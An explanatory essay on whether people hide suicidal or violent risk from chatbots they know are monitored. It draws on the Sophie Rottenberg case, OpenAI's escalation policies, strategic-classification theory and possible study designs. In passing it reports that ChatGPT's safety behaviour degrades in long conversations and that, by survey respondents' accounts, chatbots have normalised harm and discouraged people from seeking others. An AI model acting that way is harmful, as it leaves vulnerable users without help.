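# Do users hide risk from AI systems they know are watching?

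## What do AI systems watch for, and what counts as hiding?

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor conversations for signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. On OpenAI's ChatGPT, such a sign can lead to a message with a crisis-line number, an alert to a parent or friend, a ban, or a report to the police. These responses depend on what users choose to type. A user who expects that mentioning suicide will lead to a worried call from their mother can leave it out, and the software then has nothing to react to. Therapists and crisis lines face the same difficulty, because people who talk to them often know that a therapist or crisis worker can call for help without being asked. Anyone who designs these safeguards has reason to ask how many chatbot users hold back for this reason, and whether more open monitoring makes more of them do so.

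### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found months of conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the conversations in the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Reiley later shared the whole log, nearly 1,800 pages, with NPR reporters for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

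Much of the log covers ordinary things like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg also told ChatGPT that she had intermittent suicidal thoughts. Around early November 2024, she wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to because of what it would do to her family.

Her messages show that she was hiding this from other people. She told ChatGPT that she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her. "I haven't opened up about my suicidal ideation to anyone," she wrote, adding that she did not plan to. (Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent.) Reiley told NPR that the therapist had no idea, and that neither the parents nor the best friend knew how bad things were. The headline's "told no one" slightly overstates this. According to Reiley's essay, Rottenberg told her parents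 in December that she was suicidal, but in the same conversation reassured them that they did not have to worry. She described the crisis as passing and said she was committed to living.

Rottenberg's reasons for keeping quiet are much less certain. In her New York Times essay, Reiley writes that a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her daughter committed against her will, and suggests that Rottenberg kept quiet "perhaps fearing those possibilities". That fear does not appear in any of the messages quoted in the essay or by NPR. A year later, Reiley instead stressed to NPR that her daughter had always been successful and was deeply ashamed of falling apart. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log at NPR's request, also saw shame in it.

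WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, reported that the prompt Rottenberg used to create Harry told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or outside resources. These instructions would be stronger evidence of her motives if she had written them herself, but NPR found that the prompt was a popular one from Reddit. She may have chosen it for those instructions or just pasted in what other people were using.

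It matters which explanation is right, because a person who fears the hospital has reason to avoid any listener that can summon an ambulance, but less reason to avoid one that can only text a friend. For a person who is ashamed, the text to a friend may be worse. Reiley also theorizes that the chatbot itself kept her daughter from talking to people, and that without it more of her distress would have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents. She may be right, but a single case isn't enough to establish this.

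The case also isn't direct evidence of whether users hide risk when they know they are being monitored. Rottenberg died before OpenAI offered alerts to parents or chosen contacts, and the published messages don't show who she thought could read her chats. Her case is a well-documented example of a person telling a machine what she would not tell a clinician, but nobody knows what she would have typed to a machine that could notify her parents.

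### How a message becomes an alert

A risk signal is anything a person says or does that a monitor can read as a sign of danger to that person or others. The clearest kind is disclosure, which means telling a listener about a danger or a thought of harm, but a pattern of requests can also be a risk signal. OpenAI has described in a series of posts how ChatGPT detects these signals and what happens next.

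Detection starts with the model that writes the replies. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, shift into supportive language and direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help: the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and a directory of helplines elsewhere. ChatGPT responded this way to Rottenberg despite her prompt. When she wrote about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing them and gave her a six-step list that included professional support and the number 988. Her mother, Reiley, thinks the list was easy to ignore, and it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever called.

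A crisis message of this kind stays inside the conversation, and no other person need learn of it. It is also not always dependable. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the model's safety training can degrade in long exchanges, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. A reporter for Crisis Now, an outlet covering crisis care, found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave no mental health resources in a test where the text version did. A spokesperson for Character.AI, a service for talking to invented companions, had cited partnerships with two providers of crisis resources, but the same reporter needed several clicks to reach those resources from a chat.

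*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training the model to connect a request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, so that it answers a seemingly harmless question more carefully if the earlier conversation was alarming. To carry this context across separate chats, another model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

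Those measurements cover only the model's replies to scripted danger, so they don't show how real users behave once they know that notes exist. But they complicate the idea of hiding, because a user who avoids mentioning suicide may still give other signs that the system can piece together, and people can only hide the signs they recognise.

Separate detection software runs alongside the model. The tools listed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known material. Classifiers also check ChatGPT's replies before they are sent and can block them. They sometimes flag harmless text and sometimes miss harmful text. In 2025, OpenAI said that some harmful content had not been blocked because classifiers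 underestimated how serious it was.

When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff review the exchange, what surrounds it, and the user's behaviour over time. According to OpenAI, they can dismiss the flag, find a violation and ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Software can detect a phrase without identifying whether its author is a novelist, and reviewers are supposed to catch the difference. How well this works depends on the number of reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

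Escalation, which comes last, means passing a case beyond the conversation to a human reviewer, a relative, an emergency service or the police. By this definition, escalation begins when a staff member opens the chat, and some users may mind that as much as a call to their family.

### Self-harm and threats to others

What OpenAI does with a confirmed case depends on who is in danger.

| Situation | Inside ChatGPT | Who else may hear of it |
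|---|---|---|
| An adult talks of self-harm and has named no contact | Supportive reply, crisis resources | No relative or friend; as of August 2025, not the police |
| An adult talks of self-harm and has named a contact | The same, plus a warning that OpenAI may notify the contact | The contact, after human review |
| A teenager on a parent-linked account shows acute distress | Supportive reply, crisis resources | A parent, after human review |
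| A user poses an imminent and credible risk to others | Refusal, de-escalation, possibly a ban | The police |

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. In its April 2026 account of its practices, the company mentions police referral only for harm to others. For self-harm, it describes providing crisis resources, encouraging users to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help themselves.

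Under OpenAI's stated policy, an adult who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts does not face what crisis-line callers call a non-consensual intervention, an emergency response sent without the person's knowledge or agreement. Users who have heard that OpenAI reports people to the police, but not for what, may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of a response the company says it does not send.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), is the nearest thing to an outside alert for adult users. A user over 18 names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish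 in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in.

Little is known about how many people use the feature, and a spokesperson told NPR only that there was "good adoption". *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting it up may be hard for a person in crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called it a small step in the right direction but said users can easily circumvent it. Its most important property for the study of hiding is that it is voluntary. People who sign up have agreed in advance that someone may learn they are at risk, so they are probably not the people most determined to hide it.

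Teenagers have less say. Parents can link their account to their child's, and since autumn 2025 OpenAI has been able to notify them when its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI shares only what it thinks parents need to keep the child safe, not the conversations themselves. It also estimates which users are under 18 and applies stricter limits to them, so a teenager who never states an age may still get the restricted version.

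It is unclear how often parental alerts work. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised parental alerts for dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published through the family media group Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. The software may have missed the messages, or reviewers may have seen them and decided not to send an alert. Because the testers disclosed these risks openly, concealment cannot explain the missing alerts. Anyone using alert counts to measure how much teenagers hide would first have to rule out this kind of failure.

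OpenAI does report users to the police for threats to others, and its criteria do not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company published that total without a breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and without a figure for any earlier quarter. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to send information about such threats to the Canadian authorities quickly.

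Human therapists work under different rules. Reiley explains in The New York Times that most follow ethical codes with mandatory reporting rules and limits on confidentiality, which prioritize preventing suicide, homicide and abuse. In some states, a psychologist who ignores the code can face disciplinary or legal consequences. Suicidal ideation in a session typically leads to a checklist and a safety plan. Reiley asks whether Harry, too, should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. She found that the question had already reached the courts and that states were beginning to pass laws requiring safety features in AI companions.

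Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT things that her family and therapist didn't know, which is an argument for such a duty. But she may have told ChatGPT because it had no such duty. If Reiley's guess about her daughter's fear of being committed is right, applying the therapist's rules to the chatbot would also have given her a reason to hide things from it. If shame or simple convenience explains more of her choice, the duty might have deterred her less. This case alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

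### What the 0.15% figure counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known estimate of how much suicidal disclosure reaches a chatbot. It estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. NPR applied the 0.15% figure to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users and got about 1.35 million people a week.

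This figure counts only people who wrote something explicit that the system recognised. Rottenberg's message of early November would presumably have qualified. The figure leaves out anyone who only hinted, anyone who had such thoughts but used ChatGPT only for unrelated things that week, and anyone who raised the subject on another service. It also leaves out people who stayed silent because they thought someone was watching, and does not distinguish them from people who had nothing to tell. Adding up the weekly shares would not give a yearly share, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

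The count may include some people who don't belong in it. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are dangerous, and recall, the share of dangerous conversations that the system flags. When dangerous conversations are rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 people in a million write something explicit, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these error rates are invented). It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. This is one reason to have human reviewers check a flag before anyone contacts the person's family.

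Recall in this sense covers only what people have disclosed. In the example, the detector misses 150 people who wrote openly about their plans. The calculation excludes people who wrote nothing, so a company could report high recall while a growing number of users kept quiet.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. If a later estimate fell to, say, 0.10%, this could mean that fewer people were suicidal, that OpenAI had changed its definitions, or that users had become more careful about what they disclosed.

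### Ways of hiding and ways of finding out

Concealment means deliberately withholding, denying or playing down a danger. Someone who doesn't mention a danger because nobody asked isn't concealing it, and this exception matters a good deal with chatbots. Reiley complained to NPR that ChatGPT never carried out a risk assessment, the set of questions a therapist would use to judge how likely an attempt was. Without such questions, a user's silence is poor evidence of concealment.

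People who want to hide a danger from a listener have four broad options. They can avoid the subject, deny the danger when asked, or play it down by admitting to dark thoughts but calling them old, mild, or a joke. They can also take the conversation to a service or person they believe is not watching, which is called displacement. Unlike the other three, displacement still involves disclosing the danger, though perhaps to a listener with no means of getting help.

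Rottenberg played down her crisis to her parents in December. By her own account, she was untruthful with her therapist, which could mean that she denied having suicidal thoughts or that she never raised them. Her use of ChatGPT looks like displacement, but it was displacement in the strict sense only if she chose the chatbot because she believed it was not watching. The parts of the log that Reiley and NPR have quoted don't show why she chose it.

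A chilling effect is broader than hiding and occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or searches because they fear the consequences of being observed. A novelist who drops a murder scene for fear of being flagged has been chilled but has concealed no danger. The novelist is worse off, even though the monitoring results look better with one fewer false alarm. The same caution could do more harm if it stopped someone from asking how to support a suicidal friend.

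People can react in these ways only if they think someone is watching. Monitoring is visible when users know about it, and they can learn about it from a policy, a notice or a consequence. A policy is the easiest to miss. OpenAI's posts describe the whole process, from classifiers to the police, but users have to read the posts or hear about them in the news. A notice appears in the conversation, as when ChatGPT tells a user that OpenAI may contact the person they named. An ordinary crisis message is a weaker notice because it shows that the system has reacted but not whether a person will see the chat.

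Consequences are the hardest sign of monitoring to overlook, such as when a parent asks an odd question at dinner or an account stops working. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A consequence can change what the person types next time, and what their friends type once they hear about it.

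Discreet monitoring is monitoring that users do not notice during use, even if a policy mentions it. Background classifiers work this way, and safety summaries probably do for most people. The same system can be visible to one user and discreet to another, depending on what each has read. Users can also overestimate monitoring. A teenager who has heard about parental alerts may keep quiet on a linked account even if, as in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, no alert would have gone out.

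## How would hiding weaken the warning signal, and how could anyone tell?

### The choice to disclose

A person who thinks about telling a chatbot of suicidal thoughts has something to gain and something to fear. A simple model puts both on one scale. Let B be the benefit the person expects from disclosing, such as comfort, advice or the relief of having said it. Let p be the chance, in the person's own estimate, that disclosing will bring a consequence they don't want, and let C be how bad that consequence would be for them. The person discloses when

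B > p × C

Only unwanted consequences count towards C. Someone who hopes an alert will bring a friend round would count the visit towards B instead, so news of alerts could make some people more willing to talk. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked six ways a chatbot could reply to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. They were divided over immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

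The chance p is the user's own estimate, and users have little to base it on. Suppose that B is 10 and C is 200. If unwanted alerts follow 0.5% of disclosures, a well-informed user expects a loss of 1, which is less than B, and has good reason to talk. A user who believes the rate is 10% expects a loss of 20 and keeps quiet. Cutting the true rate to zero would not change that user's mind unless they heard about it.

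Teenagers could easily misjudge when ChatGPT alerts their parents. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute set off two alerts with 450 prompts, though OpenAI disputes the findings. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of earlier sensitive conversations, and suggests that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager could mention suicidal thoughts for weeks without any reaction, conclude that nobody was watching, and then find that a parent had received an alert.

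The model also roughly predicts who goes silent first. If everyone expects the same benefit, B, and holds the same belief, p, people disclose when what they stand to lose, C, is below B/p. With B at 10 and p at 1%, the cut-off is 1,000. If a news story raises p to 5%, the cut-off drops to 200, and everyone whose C is between 200 and 1,000 stops talking. Of those still talking before the story, these people had the most to lose. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and wrote that nobody would be available to watch him "if I get admitted". In the same survey, 21.3% of participants said they had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional.

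People may have reasons to hide risk besides avoiding hospital. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason. The survey asked why people chose a chatbot over a person, not whether they hid things from the chatbot. But an alert to a relative would cause the kind of worry that many of them wanted to prevent.

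The people in the most danger may also be those with the most to lose from disclosing. Varadarajan and colleagues scored each participant's ranking, with positive numbers for preferring crisis resources or a handover to a human and negative numbers for preferring that the chatbot keep talking. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. This fits the idea that people closer to danger expect to lose more from escalation (a higher C). However, they may also expect to gain more from disclosing (a higher B). Participants with past-year ideation rated help in staying safe as more important than the others did (3.66 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). A higher C makes them less likely to disclose and a higher B more likely, and the survey can't show which effect is stronger.

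The inequality is a simplification, because people in acute distress may type whatever is on their mind without weighing anything. A change in policy makes no difference to them until they have experienced its consequences.

### Strategic classification and Goodhart's law

Computer scientists study a similar choice under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the classifier and can change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features x, but sees only y. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2, and Contestant makes the change only if it costs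 less than 2.

Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office could use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

A user who hides suicidal thoughts is trying to look safe, and does so by leaving out a sentence, which takes no effort. By hiding, they give up B, the benefit they would have expected from disclosing, but avoid p × C. They hide when p × C is greater than B, which is the reverse of the disclosure inequality.

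*Strategic Classification* covers a case in which people know the classifier exactly. Chatbot users know it only from rumour and experience, and keeping it secret from them may not help. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its results. A teenager could work out part of it from an odd question their mother asks at dinner. Shao (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studies people who cannot see the current classifier and react to a weighted average of past ones. The decision-maker can then make many times more mistakes than if everyone knew the current rule. One of Shao's multipliers is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. That number comes from an abstract game and can't be applied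 to ChatGPT, but the mechanism is plausible. A user who remembers a story about police at someone's door may keep hiding things long after the company has changed its policy.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies a case closer to concealment, in which people cannot invent features but can leave them out, as when an applicant omits a bad test score. What they withhold depends on the classifier, because it creates their reason to withhold. The paper describes "truthful" classifiers, which give nobody a reason to hide anything. An admissions office might move towards this by treating a missing score as a bad one. A chatbot company can't treat silence about suicide as a warning sign, because very few of its users mention suicide in any given week. To get truthful answers, it would have to raise B or lower p × C until disclosing was worthwhile for almost everyone.

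A classifier can rely on features that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message contains a malware link can reword the text, but removing the link would defeat the message's purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers had badly estimated how hard each feature was to change. For suicide risk, an explicit statement is about the easiest feature to remove. Signs that people don't recognize as signs, or can't easily suppress, would be more likely to remain.

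Hardt and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law: "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law. Concealment best fits the one it calls adversarial, because people change what they show in response to how someone else uses it. Mentions of suicide are a fairly good guide to danger as long as they have no unwelcome consequences. Once a mention can lead to a phone call, people who dread the call stop mentioning suicide, and the remaining mentions come increasingly from people who don't mind the call or don't expect one.

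Hiding would probably weaken the warning signal without making it collapse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that earlier mathematical work found cases where Goodhart's law holds and cases where it doesn't. Many people in distress want someone to respond, so they have no reason to hide. How much the signal weakens depends on how many users are like them.

### What a lost disclosure costs

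Three things have to happen before a detector can flag a person at risk. The person must still be using the service, must disclose the danger, and must do so in a way the detector recognises. If u is the share of at-risk users who still use the service, d is the share of those who disclose, and r is recall, the share of disclosures that the detector flags, then

share of at-risk users flagged = u × d × r

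In an invented example, a service has 1,000 users at risk of suicide. All of them use it (u = 1), 60% disclose (d = 0.6), and the detector catches 80% of disclosures (r = 0.8), so it flags 480 people. The company then starts alerting relatives, and users find out. One in ten at-risk users leaves (u = 0.9), and the share of the remaining 900 who disclose drops to 45% (d = 0.45). The same detector now flags 324 people. The company has lost nearly a third of its flags, yet any test of the detector would still show a recall of 80%.

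The new policy could still help more people than the old one, despite the hiding. Suppose a flag used to produce only a crisis message, which helped 5% of the people flagged, or 24 people. If an alert to a relative helps 10%, the new policy helps 32.4 people on average. It helps more people than the old policy whenever the alert helps more than about 7.4% of the people flagged.

But this counts only the help that comes through flags. Disclosing may do some good by itself, because the person has put the thought into words and received a decent reply. Let v be the share of disclosers who benefit in this way, whether or not the detector flags them. Under the old policy 600 people disclosed, and under the new one 405 do. The totals are

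old policy: 24 + 600v

new policy: 32.4 + 405v

The two policies help the same number of people when 195v = 8.4, which makes v about 4.3%. Below that, the new policy helps more people, and above it the old policy does. If v is 2%, the new policy helps 40.5 people and the old policy helps 36. If v is 10%, the new policy helps 72.9 and the old policy helps 84.

The break-even point also depends on whether the users who leave disclose elsewhere. If 60 of the 100 who left disclose on another service and benefit just as much, the loss of disclosers falls from 195 to 135 and the break-even point rises to about 6.2%. If none of the 100 tell anyone, it stays at 4.3%.

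Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, but the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some idea of what they might be. Participants who reported that a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 means no association. This is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, and gives little support for assuming that a crisis message helps many people.

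Some evidence also suggests that the conversation itself can help. Among the 98 participants who answered the relevant question, help with organising their thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most strongly correlated (0.39) with having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges. But 54.0% of all participants, and 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts, said a chatbot had at some point normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. If conversations with a particular chatbot do more harm than good, v is negative, and losing disclosures to it may do no harm. All these figures rely on what people remembered and reported, and the 0.39 is only a correlation, so they can't provide values for the formula.

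Showing that an alert policy makes some users hide risk would not be enough to reject it. Critics and defenders of the policy would both need evidence on whether its alerts help enough people to make up for the lost disclosures.

### Why a fall in flags is ambiguous

The example specifies how many users left and how many went quiet, but those numbers are invented. A real company would see only that its flags fell from 480 to 324. Each of the following changes would produce the same fall.

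| What changed | At-risk users | u | d | r | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 480 |
| Fewer people at risk | 675 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 324 |
| Less disclosure | 1,000 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.8 | 324 |
| Departure from the service | 1,000 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 324 |
| A weaker detector | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 324 |

If flags fell after a company introduced alerts, the company would probably like to believe that fewer users were at risk, while a critic would say that users were disclosing less. The number of flags fits both explanations equally well, and several such changes may happen at once.

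Child protection offers an example of this difficulty. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual exploitation from online platforms and others. NCMEC (2025) announced that reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because a new feature let platforms bundle many reports about one viral event. The NZ Herald reported that when NCMEC undid the bundling, the total still fell, but only to 29.2 million incidents. The change in counting therefore accounted for 8.7 million of the apparent drop of 15.7 million, or more than half.

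NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the most likely factor in the remaining fall was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a platform from reading messages between users. It also said that some platforms were not reporting as they should. NCMEC did not think abuse had declined, but it could reach this conclusion only because it knew about the encryption and could recount the bundled incidents. Someone who saw only the two annual totals might have thought there was less abuse.

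Counts of chatbot alerts can have the same problems. OpenAI has extended its parental alerts to cases where it deactivates a linked teen account over violent threats, and the Youth AI Safety Institute notes that the company also added alerts about eating disorders. Totals from before and after these changes can't be compared. The number of alerts may also depend on how many cases OpenAI's small review team has time to read.

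The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. The reports may contain only that count and a description of the operator's protocols, so they can't include the number of users. If an operator makes 10,000 referrals among 10 million users in one year and 11,000 among 12 million in the next, the published count rises by 10% even though referrals per user fall by about 8%.

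Goodhart's law could affect the operators as well as their users. If newspapers treat a high count as a sign of a dangerous product, an operator has a reason to make its detector less sensitive. If they treat it as a sign of diligence, the operator has a reason to show a crisis message at the slightest hint of risk. Either change would alter the count Californians see, even if the number of suicidal users stayed the same.

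### Studies that could separate the causes

When detected disclosures drop, a changed detector is the easiest cause to rule out. A company can run its old detector on new conversations alongside the current one. If the old one also finds fewer disclosures, the update doesn't explain the drop. People should also read a random sample of conversations that neither version flagged, because both could miss users who switch from plain statements to hints.

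Scripted tests provide another check. When the Youth AI Safety Institute repeated its prompts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. Concealment can't explain these failures because the messages were scripted, but that also means the tests can't show whether real teenagers have stopped talking.

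To measure a change in disclosure, a company could randomly assign users to two groups. One group would see a notice explaining that staff may review signs of self-harm and alert someone, and the other would have only the ordinary privacy policy. With enough users, both groups would contain about the same share of people at risk, and the same detector would run on both, so a difference in flags would come from the notice. The company would have to count everyone it originally assigned, including people who left, because counting only active users would miss any effect on u, the share who stay. The result would probably understate the effect of monitoring as a whole, because many users in the group without the notice would already have read about alerts in the news.

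The experiment is ethically difficult because, if the notice does make people hide risk, some of those who see it will go without help they would otherwise have received. But leaving out the notice keeps users less informed about who may read their words, so it isn't clearly kinder. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants ranked openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted from a chatbot, behind honesty about uncertainty. Researchers would normally ask for consent, but a consent form that explained the purpose would tell everyone about the monitoring. A more defensible version would give both groups a true notice and vary only its wording or timing. An independent ethics board could set a limit in advance at which the trial must stop. Both groups should receive the same crisis support throughout.

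A staggered rollout needs no special notice. The company introduces alerts in some regions or groups of accounts before others and compares how disclosure changes in each. In an invented example, the weekly share of users who disclose falls from 0.150% to 0.130% where alerts have started, and from 0.150% to 0.145% over the same weeks where they haven't. The second group's fall of 0.005 percentage points is an estimate of what would have happened without alerts, so the estimated effect of the alerts is the remaining 0.015 points. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It is also unreliable if the launch makes national news, because people who don't have alerts yet will start being careful too.

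If alerts save lives, the groups that get them last go longer without that protection. That delay is easier to justify when a company can't launch everywhere at once, as with OpenAI's teen features, which it introduced gradually. Some group has to be last, and drawing lots is a fair way to choose which. Slowing a launch for research would need a much stronger argument, particularly for children.

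Anonymous surveys can reach people who have stopped telling a chatbot about their risk or stopped using it. Researchers would ask current and former users whether they had recently had suicidal thoughts and whether they had told the chatbot. Among those who had such thoughts, the share who told it is a direct estimate of d. If the share reporting suicidal thoughts stayed level while flags fell by a third, lower risk would be a poor explanation for the fall. Researchers have used the same idea in the army, comparing soldiers' anonymous answers with those they gave under their own names. An outside body should run the survey, since people who hide things from a company's chatbot have little reason to trust the company's questionnaire. The survey would also need to include people who don't use AI for support. Varadarajan and colleagues required participants to have used a chatbot for support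 in the past year, which excludes anyone who avoided chatbots altogether because of monitoring.

If a survey is truly anonymous, researchers can't send help to a respondent who writes that they are in immediate danger. Survey teams can give everyone crisis numbers and say clearly at the start that nobody will follow up. Secretly keeping a way to trace people in an emergency would break the promise of anonymity that led them to answer honestly.

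None of these designs measures whether people came to more harm. To find out, researchers would have to link chatbot accounts to outcomes such as emergency visits, suicide attempts and deaths. A fall in flags would suggest that users were hiding more if attempts stayed the same, but the policy might be working if attempts fell too. These results would still be hard to interpret, because a successful alert may send someone to hospital, so a rise in hospital visits could reflect better help.

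Linking users' private conversations to their medical records is also the most intrusive of these designs. A separate institution could match the records and return only totals, so that neither the company nor the hospital saw the other's data. But users who learned of the link would have another reason to keep quiet. If researchers asked for consent, the people who agreed would probably be those who worry least about being watched, who are the least useful for a study of hiding.

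### How large an experiment would have to be

Explicit disclosures are so rare that an experiment on ordinary users has to be huge. Suppose that 0.15% of users disclose in a given week without a notice, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and that a notice reduces this by a tenth, to 0.135%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of announcing one when there is none (the 5% level). If q₁ and q₂ are the two shares, the number of users needed in each arm is approximately

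n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. With q₁ = 0.0015 and q₂ = 0.00135, the formula gives about 990,000 users per arm, or nearly two million in total. Around 1,485 people would disclose in the arm without the notice and 1,337 in the arm with it, so the result would depend on a difference of about 150 people. The notice would have kept these people from disclosing that week, which gives an ethics board some idea of the harm the trial could do.

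The number of users required rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a fall of almost a third, as in the worked example, would require about 83,000 users per arm, while detecting a fall of one twentieth would require about 4.1 million.

All this assumes that the detector makes no mistakes. With the invented error rates used earlier (90% of explicit disclosures caught, 1% of everyone else wrongly flagged), a 10% fall in disclosure would reduce the total number of flags by little more than 1%. Researchers who only counted flags would need about 9.8 million users per arm to notice it. Having people check the flags would bring the required number of users back down, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations, most of them harmless.

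Outside researchers rarely have data on this scale. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the conversations of people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, and even there the researchers found and verified only 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Smaller studies are possible if researchers recruit people already known to be at risk. Detecting a fall in disclosure from 60% to 45% would take about 170 such people per arm, and a fall from 60% to 54% about 1,065. But those people would know that researchers were studying them, and might be more open or more guarded than when they use their own accounts alone.

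The providers are therefore the main organizations that could run an experiment on ordinary use. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users as of September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and about 0.2% of them would be enough to fill both arms of the experiment. OpenAI would also decide whether anyone else saw the result, unless it publicly registered the design beforehand and gave independent researchers access to the counts.

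## Do people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals who can act on them?

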